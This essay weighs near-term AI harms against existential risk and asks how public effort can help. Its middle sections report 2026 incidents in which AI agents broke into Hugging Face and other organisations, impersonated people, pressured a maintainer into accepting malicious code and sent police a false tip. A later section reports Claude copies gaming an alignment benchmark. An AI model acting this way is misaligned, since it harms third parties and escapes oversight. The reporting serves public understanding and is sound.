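# Near-term AI issues or existential risk: where public engagement can help

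## Near-term issues, existential risk and public engagement: what the words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm on very different scales. A chatbot can give a teenager dangerous advice today. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system could one day permanently escape human control. Experts have argued for over a decade about which kind of danger deserves attention first. People outside the field now face the same question when they decide where a vote, a complaint or a donation might help. Some advise them to leave the distant dangers to specialists and concentrate on the AI already in use.

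### Four terms

**Near-term issues** are harms from AI systems that are in use now or will be soon, such as unfair automated decisions, job loss, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and chatbots that harm children. Most come from *deployed systems*, which people or organisations already use. For example, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by November 2026 at least eight US states were suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The states allege that the chatbot hurts children and has coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the chatbot.

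**Existential risk** is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The usual AI example is a superintelligence, a machine smarter than people across a wide range of tasks, that takes over the world and kills everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The definition excludes a disaster that kills millions if humanity recovers from it, and a temporary loss of control, such as when developers lose control of an AI system but shut it down two days later.

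**Alignment research** is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives the example of avoiding "negative side effects", the damage a machine does while pursuing another goal. His near-term case is a military drone meant to kill terrorists that also kills civilians. His long-term case is a superintelligence meant to trade on the stock market that physically attacks people. Baum treats the two as one unsolved technical problem.

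**Public engagement** is anything people outside the field do to affect AI, such as voting, complaining, protesting, giving money, reporting harm or taking part in consultations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter drew over 30,000 signatories. Signing it counts as public engagement for a teacher but not for an AI researcher, so the total does not measure public engagement alone.

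The letter also drew objections from other researchers who work on AI risks, who argued that it focused too much on speculative dangers and overlooked harms the industry was already causing. This objection was already several years old.

### Presentists and futurists

In his 2016 article, Baum described two groups of experts. One wanted action now against superintelligent machines, however many decades away they might be, because the catastrophe would be so large. The other thought the fear was premature and preferred to work on existing AI. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the first group "futurists", who hold that attention should go to radically transformative future AI, and the second "presentists", who hold that it should go to existing and near-term AI. He adds that some experts accept both claims.

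Baum traces the futurists to the first decades of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good wrote of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When these early predictions failed, most researchers turned to systems built for one task, and many came to regard talk of human-level machines as bad for their reputation. In the 2010s, deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) began to produce striking results, and Bostrom's book appeared. People took the futurists seriously again, and the presentists objected. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her example was discrimination, including racial bias in software that assesses criminal defendants.

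According to Baum, futurists and presentists start from different concerns. Some futurists want to build general intelligence, a long-standing ambition of the field. Others start from the ethical principle that all lives count equally, including future lives, which could vastly outnumber those of people alive now. For them, anything that might end humanity outweighs almost everything else, even at a low probability. Presentists tend to start with existing systems and distrust claims that nobody can test. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality leads one person to oppose racial bias in sentencing and another to set that issue aside in favour of the far future.

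He bases this account on his own reading, observation and conversations with both sides, so the paper is an informed sketch and doesn't count how many experts held each view. It describes experts, and in his account neither faction was primarily telling the public what to do.

### What "near" and "long" mix together

Two years later a second paper questioned the labels themselves. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found that writers were using one pair of words for several things at once. They separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

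- *Capabilities*: does the issue come from today's systems or from much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: do the effects fall on society now or far into the future?
- *Certainty*: do people understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- *Extremity*: how large is the harm?

The first two are competing definitions of "near-term", and the other two are closer to motives. One person works on bias in current AI systems because the evidence for it is solid, and another works on superintelligence because the stakes are high. These motives conflict because the largest imaginable harms are mostly ones that have never happened.

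Two examples show what the scheme adds.

| Dimension | Racial bias in software that assesses defendants | A superintelligence that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems already in use | Systems far beyond today's |
| Impacts | Immediate for the defendant; possibly lasting for society | Permanent |
| Certainty | Journalists have reported cases; the long-run effect is unknown | Speculative; experts disagree about whether it could happen |
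| Extremity | Grave for the people it reaches | The largest possible |

The second column behaves as the label "long-term" would predict. The first does not quite fit "near-term", because of its second row. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have very long-lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. Baum thought it possible that present cases of racial bias would have limited long-term effect. Nobody in this exchange measured anything, so the disagreement stays open, but a two-way split between near and long hides it altogether. (Prunkl and Whittlestone have some stake in the point. They place most of their own work in exactly this area, the later effects of fairly ordinary AI, and say that others have neglected it.)

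The confusion has caused practical problems. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, and the dispute over dates obscured that.

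People's priorities also depend on their values. Someone who believes that the worst-off should come first has a reason to work on discrimination whatever the forecasts for superintelligence. It is reasonable that better evidence about AI will not change that person's priorities much.

In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues objected to the two labels for a different reason. They wrote that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near term" is a poor name for them. They also objected to calling failures of control "long term", because these could do significant harm within a decade, if they had not already begun to.

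### The agents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The systems were *agents*, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs and using websites without a person directing each step. Most cases happened while the companies or outside evaluators were testing how good the models were at hacking.

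The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that about 700 agents took part, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they were active inside the platform for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached five datasets and no other customer content.

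The Associated Press listed the cases that followed in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed that its models had hacked one company, and Google disclosed three. Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics, though it reached no personal information. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip went to spam and no officer received it. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that in October agents in an outside firm's test probed the institute's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

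The reported totals need care because they count different things. Reuters reported in *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations, but it was notifying anyone whose site its models *may* have affected. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but an incident under investigation is not a confirmed break-in. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reported that UK government testers counted 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in tests with permissive rules.

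On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it "lost control" of its agents over 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has yet tested the allegations.

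### A near-term issue or an early loss of control?

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, takes the first view. He dismissed talk of rogue machines as "science fiction fantasies" and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Each description suits the party that offers it. Bonta needs to show that OpenAI could have known better, while OpenAI would rather treat the problem as one its whole industry shares. Its spokesman said more or less that when he complained that the suit singled the company out.

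There is good evidence of ordinary carelessness. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, NPR reported. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their break-ins to test environments that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet. But carelessness is a better explanation of why nobody stopped the agents than of what they did. In a British government test over the summer, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. A locked-down network would have prevented the harm but would not have changed the model's behaviour.

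So the incidents are near-term issues in the sense that existing systems caused them and identifiable organisations were harmed. They are also failures of control in the ordinary sense. They are not existential, because the known damage was limited and nobody lost control permanently. We cannot tell from these incidents alone whether small failures of this kind make a large one more likely, since that depends on future systems. The incidents fit awkwardly on Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions because they combine frontier AI (the most capable models of the time) with immediate effects, high certainty about what happened and, so far, low extremity.

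The vocabulary also has a gap. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research system that OpenAI had not released. A campaign strictly about deployed systems would therefore not have covered the attack, even though it did present-day harm to a real victim. Baum had foreseen something like this when he wrote that what is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI. He hoped that researchers who were used to caring about effects on society would continue to do so when that happened.

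### Three audiences

For a researcher, "put present harms first" is advice about which problems to study. Most of the original dispute was about this, and Prunkl and Whittlestone also address their recommendations to researchers, asking them to say which sense of "near-term" they mean and to state the assumptions behind their priorities. For a policymaker, the same advice is about which rules to write and which agencies to fund. Baum observed that policy circles already leaned towards near-term issues, so a presentist who approached them found a receptive audience.

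A member of the public is choosing how to use a few hours, some money and a vote. The older papers offer little guidance on that choice. Baum remarks that the public, too, tends to favour near-term issues, but the study he cites concerns climate change and the economy. Arguments made for one audience also need further work before they apply to another. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought nobody could work on the problem productively yet. His claim is about research, so it does not directly apply to someone deciding whether to write to a legislator about how companies test their agents.

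## The argument that the public should concentrate on deployed systems

Take a nurse who worries about AI and has one free hour a week. She cannot help to design a safer frontier model. She can complain when her hospital's software ranks urgent patients too low, and the hospital or a regulator may act on the complaint. Anyone who therefore advises her to leave existential risk to specialists relies on five premises:

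1. Reducing existential risk from AI depends on alignment research.
2. Alignment research requires rare skills.
3. Most people lack those skills.
4. People can affect the AI systems that they use or that make decisions about them.
5. People should put their effort where it has an effect.

The argument concludes that most people should concentrate on deployed systems. None of its five premises concerns how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone could accept them all and still advise the nurse to go to the complaints office.

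Even some people who campaign to prevent extinction support the premises about skill. PauseAI's *Take action* is a web page by a group that wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. A 2024 version said that people just starting out in alignment should consider switching to advocacy unless they were "extremely skilled" or had important new insights. The group thought that, without a pause, they would not have time to build a useful career. In the online discussion *Is this community over-emphasizing AI alignment?*, one participant said that some alignment problems seemed open to anyone with a few courses in machine learning, while others seemed hopeless without years of mathematics and computer science.

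Premise 4 has support from a similar source. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article that calls for a broader movement, says that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. But the article recommends using that leverage against extinction risk too.

### Improbability and distraction

Many people who want more attention on present systems give a different reason, which is that extinction by AI is too unlikely or speculative to be a priority. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, replied in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that the risk of extinction from AI should not be ranked with those two.

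In the past, one species has wiped out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat. Proponents argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories by themselves. Building such an economy would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. Giving an AI system control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint.

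A common objection is that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves priority because the loss would be so great. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation always favours prioritising the extinction risk. They point out that countries spend relatively little on preventing a large asteroid strike, even though one could end humanity, because it is so unlikely.

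The asteroid comparison is weaker than it looks because scientists can use craters to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but superintelligence has no such record. The essay also never gives a probability for "extremely unlikely", and someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% is not making Pascal's wager. The checkpoints help only if people recognise them in time. The Hugging Face attack was a far smaller danger than those the essay discusses, but it gives reason to doubt human supervision.

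In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023), then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that much of the urgency about superintelligence came from extrapolating one trend, the improvement of models with more data and computing power. He thought the trend might stop as good training text ran out and costs rose, and that statistical methods might never reproduce the breadth of human intelligence. He accepted that nobody could rule out superintelligence, but wanted policymakers to focus on more certain problems until better evidence appeared.

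Part of O'Shaughnessy's case is out of date. He wrote that, on closer inspection, humans usually turned out to have a central role in the most striking examples of AI autonomy. As OpenAI describes it, the Hugging Face attack is a counterexample. It weakens one reason for thinking superintelligence is far off, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

Both essays also claim that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Richards and colleagues reason that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that researchers have limited time. Whether attention has shifted in this way is an empirical question, separate from the claim about probability. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still believe that alarm about it was crowding out work on mass surveillance, or could think the chance negligible and the talk harmless.

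In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, set out its institutional position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) the sole focus. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticise *longtermism*, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They accuse its supporters of "false precision". They argue that surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that multiplying those judgements by the interests of countless future generations produces a figure that no present concern can match. They also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a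 violation of basic rights.

This position does not depend on what the public is unable to do. Loi and colleagues, who want affected communities to take part in governing AI, use a different argument to reach much the same priority as the one the five premises support.

| Source | Do most people lack the skills for alignment research? | Is extinction by AI too unlikely or speculative to be a priority? | Does talk of it draw attention from present harms? |
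|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Not part of the argument | Yes, very unlikely | Yes |
| O'Shaughnessy | Not part of the argument | Yes, speculative | Yes, a danger for policymakers |
| Loi and colleagues | Not part of the argument | The risk is serious, but the estimates are unreliable | Yes |
| PauseAI | Yes, including most beginners in the field | No | Not part of the argument |

Only one group in the table argues from the public's lack of research skills, and it does so to recruit people for campaigns about extinction. The argument that the public should concentrate on deployed systems must therefore be missing a premise.

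### The missing comparison

Premise 1 is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody can make a superintelligence safe without alignment research, or that alignment research is the only thing that reduces the risk. The conclusion follows only from the second claim, which is much stronger. If research is necessary but other things help too, the nurse could donate to researchers or press for rules that give them more time.

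A little notation makes the gap precise. Let *L(r)* be the expected loss from a risk *r*, meaning how bad the outcome would be multiplied by its probability. Let *q(r, c)* be the fraction of that loss that one hour of a person's effort removes through a channel *c*. A channel is a route by which effort can reduce a risk, such as research, a complaint to a company or a message to a legislator. The loss that the hour removes is then

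*L(r) × q(r, c)*

The premises about skill show that *q*(existential, research) is close to zero for most people. They leave every other channel for existential risk open. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to show that the best channel for near-term harm beats the best of *all* the channels for existential risk:

max over *c* of *L*(near-term) × *q*(near-term, *c*) > max over *c* of *L*(existential) × *q*(existential, *c*)

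In an example with invented numbers, the expected loss is 1 from near-term harm and 100 from existential risk. An hour spent on a complaint removes one millionth of the near-term loss. An hour of amateur research removes none of the loss from existential risk, so the result depends on how much an hour of political pressure would remove.

| How the nurse spends her hour | Expected loss | Fraction removed | Loss removed | Result |
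|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a deployed system | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | The benchmark |
| Amateur alignment research | 100 | 0 | 0 | Near-term work wins |
| Political pressure, if weak | 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.0000001 | Near-term work wins tenfold |
| Political pressure, if moderate | 100 | 1 in a hundred million | 0.000001 | They break even |
| Political pressure, if strong | 100 | 1 in ten million | 0.00001 | Near-term work loses tenfold |

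The nurse has the same skills in every row, and she can affect the hospital's software in all of them. But her best choice depends on the strength of political pressure, which is not in any of the premises. The expected loss from the risk that pressure addresses is a hundred times larger, so pressure prevents as much expected loss as a complaint does even if it removes only a hundredth as large a share of its risk.

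The two neighbouring arguments affect other parts of the calculation. The claim that extinction is improbable lowers *L*(existential). If extinction were a hundred times less likely than the example assumes, the expected loss would fall from 100 to 1, and even strong political pressure would come out behind by a factor of ten. A defender could save the conclusion this way, but it would then depend on the claim about probability, and the nurse's lack of training would hardly matter.

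According to the distraction claim, an hour of campaigning about extinction would also make near-term harm worse. In the example, an hour of strong political pressure removes as much loss as ten hours of complaints. The added near-term harm would therefore have to cancel the benefit of nine hours of complaints before near-term work was equally effective.

Side effects can also favour near-term work. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which violations of human rights erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity then cannot deal with existential threats. They call this chain about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, though they offer no estimate for either. If an hour of complaints also removed one hundred-millionth of the existential loss in this way, the hour's total value in the example would double.

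They would probably object to the whole exercise, because it measures rights violations and extinction on one scale. That position is coherent, and it gives anyone who holds it a reason to work on discrimination regardless of these numbers and of whether the nurse could do research.

### What campaigners ask people to do

Campaigners reply to the premises about skill by saying that their outreach was never meant to recruit amateur researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has studied advanced AI for over two decades, is a good test case because alignment was once its main work. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said that policy, communications and research on governance now came first. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Its main audience is policymakers, but it also addresses the public because elected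 politicians want to please their constituents. It therefore expects regulation to become more likely as more people call for it.

The requests to volunteers match that purpose. In August 2026 MIRI asked visitors to its website not to do research but to contact their representatives and pledge to join a march in Washington, which will go ahead only if 100,000 others also pledge. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, and its *How You Can Help* offers tools for emailing, writing to or phoning lawmakers in one to three minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* has a two-step form for contacting lawmakers. Humans in Control (2026), a grassroots organisation founded that January, wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 US election.

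At three minutes each, the nurse could send twenty messages in her hour, although twenty from one person are unlikely to count twenty times.

Earlier outreach did recruit researchers, but it targeted elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money created a supply of talent for AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Social videos change the strategy by targeting a mass audience. One episode of the popular science series SciShow, which ControlAI sponsored, drew 1.8 million views.

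The reply has exceptions. *Fighting For Our Lives*, a post on what ordinary people can do, cites Foldit, an online game about protein structure. Its players worked out the structure of a protein involved in the transmission of the AIDS virus after researchers had failed to do so for over a decade. The post expresses hope for something similar in alignment, if there is any way to do it. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* proposes two kinds of research that need less technical skill, testing models for dangerous abilities and summarising existing studies. It also suggests donations, protests and conversations with friends.

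The main campaigns therefore use channels that the premises about skill do not cover. This is a fair answer to the argument as written, but it shows only that the channels exist. A million people can watch a video without it leading to any change in the law, so *q* might still be one in a billion.

### How a defender can respond

A defender could try to close the gap by denying that ordinary people have any influence over advanced AI. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* quotes a version of this view from Marius Hobbhahn's scenario set in the late 2020s, in which only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military can affect where AI is heading, and everyone else is a frustrated bystander. If that were accurate, political pressure would do nothing and the argument's conclusion would be much easier to defend. But Hobbhahn was describing an imagined future,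 and the post that quotes him calls the view too pessimistic. Neither measures how much influence the public has. Anyone who accepts the scenario would also have to explain why the public can influence the same companies' present products but not their next ones.

A more cautious defender could refuse to do the calculation, because no experiment can distinguish one in a billion from one in ten million, and in the example that difference determines the result. Some people who care a great deal about AI risk also distrust such calculations. Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote that cost-effectiveness is "simply not very useful" as a concept in AI safety. One of his reasons is that the field lacks talent more than money and cannot buy the talent it needs.

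This is the better of the two responses, but it weakens both sides. If nobody can estimate the effect of political pressure, nobody can claim that near-term work does more good. The defender then has to fall back on the rule of thumb that, when effects are this uncertain, people should choose the work whose results they can see. The nurse will find out whether the hospital fixed its software, but she will never find out whether her letter made extinction less likely. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy commentator Anton Leicht makes the related point that road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, while AI safety has no such measure.

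This rule is sensible for anyone who wants to learn from mistakes. But it is also a sixth premise, and it draws attention away from every disaster that has not happened yet.

The most serious response is that uninformed pressure could do harm, which would make *q* negative. Leicht made the fullest case for this in September 2025, when he wrote that a popular movement for AI safety was "quite likely to do more harm than good". He thinks the policies worth demanding change too fast for a mass movement to keep up. A movement built earlier around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by that date have been stuck with an unworkable demand. Supporters measure success by the original demand, so they feel betrayed when the movement changes it.

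He also expects that more popular causes, such as hostility to large technology companies, would take over the movement. Organised campaigns could also make real public concern look fake. In his account, opposition from the populist right helped persuade 99 senators to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and it worked because the senators believed it was genuine. If funders had already been building a movement on the populist right, the ban's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as staged.

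Finally, he fears that a movement's excesses would discredit the experts. In April 2026, for example, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Tamsin Leake says publicity can also backfire because people who hear that AI is powerful may decide to build it. She thinks, though she isn't sure, that this does more harm than the resulting fear does good. For example, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a warning, but according to Transformer it was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

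These worries are serious, but they are mostly predictions and do not cover every channel. The comparison uses the *best* channel for existential risk, so showing that one channel does harm isn't enough. Leicht objects to a mass movement but praises expert advocacy, so the nurse could still donate to an expert organisation. Public opinion also helped in his own example of the state-law ban. Ignorance can do damage on near-term issues too, since a badly informed campaign about hospital software might get a useful tool withdrawn. The defender would have to show that ignorance does *more* damage when the subject is extinction. That may well be true, because the technical questions are harder and nobody sees the results.

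Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, answered Leicht on practical grounds. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. If he is right, the public will exert pressure in any case, and people who stay away leave that pressure to others.

Leicht does support public engagement by narrow groups with one concern each. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and he suggests that others could form around jobs or artists' copyright. This is close to the advice the nurse received at the start, but for almost the opposite reason. Leicht thinks a public movement could have a considerable effect on existential risk, and he expects that effect to be bad.

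## What people without training can contribute to alignment research

People who advise leaving existential risk to specialists assume that alignment research takes rare skills that people without training lack. Whether they are right depends on what alignment researchers do.

### A typical project

One project from Anthropic's research fellowship is a fair example of the work. The fellows took a language model with a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a second model on those numbers, and it developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. The effect persisted even after they rigorously filtered the data, but it appeared only when the two models shared a base model. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, so a developer who trains a new model on an older one's output could copy a fault that nobody can see in the data.

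Other projects try to repair a fault in a model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes this as a slow loop of proposing a method, running the experiment, and checking that the fix works elsewhere without making the model less capable. The table shows the steps of this loop for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user instead of sticking to the truth.

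| Step | In a project on sycophancy | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a fault and a way to measure it | Collect questions in which the user states a false belief | Judgement about what matters; knowledge of existing tests |
| Read earlier work | Find out what other researchers have tried | Ability to follow technical papers |
| Propose a method | Have the model write answers that resist the user's pressure, and use them as training examples | Understanding of how models learn |
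| Train the model | Write the code and run it on a specialised chip | Programming and machine-learning engineering |
| Check the result | Test the model on new questions, and on mathematics and general knowledge | Statistics, and suspicion of good news |

The nurse could help with the first row right away. She hears patients repeat wrong ideas about their medicines, and she can say which of them a chatbot should never agree with. Only someone who can program or read the research could help with the other rows.

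MATS is a fellowship that places people with experienced AI safety researchers. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows how it weighted these skills in 2026. For experimental research, the scoring formula gave 50% of the marks to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. This suggests that years of mathematics are probably not essential for experimental alignment work, though theoretical work may well be different. Background mattered more than mathematics. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 for applicants whose experience was distant from the projects they wanted to join, so they could get at most 80 marks out of 100.

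### Getting in

For its summer 2026 programme, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers (5.7%). A language model screened out about a tenth of the applicants, and a scoring formula then removed well over half of the rest. Policy research was no easier to enter, with offers going to 17 of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track (3.8%) and 107 of the 1,683 who chose experimental research (6.4%). These rates are rough because applicants could choose several tracks.

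The other 94% may also have been capable of the work, because MATS would have run out of places however good the applicants were. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme as the largest so far, and it has only 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Still, the rates show how little room there is for someone with an hour a week. The general application alone takes one to two hours, according to *Applying to MATS*, and reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews may follow.

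Formal credentials matter less than outsiders might expect. According to USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers site notice, applicants to Anthropic's four-month fellowship don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, which many people could learn, though someone without that skill, such as a nurse who has never programmed, would have to learn it first.

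The field they would join is small. Somewhere around a thousand people worked on AI safety in 2025, and that includes policy and advocacy staff. In June 2026 a forum post, *PSA*, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning a superintelligence. Its list consists of the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. The post classes most other safety work as indirect, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying policy. (The two people who wrote it work on AI safety but not on alignment, and they later toned down the title.)

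One respondent estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The two counts differ mainly because the respondent included research on existing models, reasoning that many of its methods will probably still matter for more powerful ones. Others thought that what works on current systems reveals little about superintelligent ones.

This disagreement matters to people outside the field because almost everything they can offer concerns models that already exist. They can contribute to alignment research if it includes work on those models, but hardly at all if only work on superintelligence counts.

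### Foldit, and whether alignment has a score

Those who hope for a larger public role in alignment research often think of Foldit, the online protein game. *Fighting For Our Lives* describes it as a University of Washington project for people with little or no scientific background. The post, written by a non-programmer, calls a similar project for alignment a long shot.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, usually a very stable one. A Foldit player bends and twists the chain on a screen, and the software scores each new shape by how stable it would be. Players keep the changes that raise the score, undo the others and build on one another's results.

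The score replaces the expert who would otherwise judge each attempt. A player can improve a shape without knowing the chemistry that makes it stable, and a bad attempt wastes nobody else's time. Scientists only need to look at the best shapes, which they can compare with laboratory measurements.

Researchers score models on some alignment problems, such as deception and *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request). They use public *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. But a higher benchmark score is weaker evidence of success than a higher Foldit score, as an experiment by Anthropic shows.

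Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an attempt to have a weak model teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising machines smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days.

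Some of the copies tried to game the test. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry. The best legitimate method scored almost perfectly on small models, but when Anthropic applied it to a large production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one idea at that scale, so the failure may not be fundamental.

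Anthropic had also picked the problem because it came with a single objective score. "Most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as this one," the company wrote. Nobody has a comparable score for getting a model to reveal everything it knows, or for supervising work that no human can judge. On such problems an expert has to read each proposal. If a thousand amateurs each sent in one idea and an expert spent half an hour on each, the reading would take 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks. In a field with a few hundred researchers, the ideas could easily be worth less than the time spent reading them.

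### Choosing a model's values

Researchers also have to decide what a model should do when people disagree about right and wrong, and programming skill gives them no special authority on that.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, let members of the public write the rules for a model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they did it. They used Constitutional AI, a technique in which developers write down a list of principles, the "constitution", and train the model to follow it. The public version took six steps:

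1. The team recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. It left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, starting from 21 examples that the team supplied. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. In all they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
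3. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with requests that training could not satisfy, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
5. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. It merged statements that overlapped and turned the result into principles.
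6. It trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and compared them.

The score in the fourth step multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. For a statement *s*,

*score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)*

The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. A statement that both groups liked equally needed the support of about 85% of each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.72. If 95% of the larger group (708 people) and only 30% of the smaller one (386 people) had agreed with a statement, it would have had the support of about 72% of all participants. But its score would have been 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, so it would have failed.

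This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule, because one group could not simply outvote the other. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds, and it found two. If fifty people scattered through the larger group had all rejected a statement, that group's agreement would have fallen by just seven percentage points.

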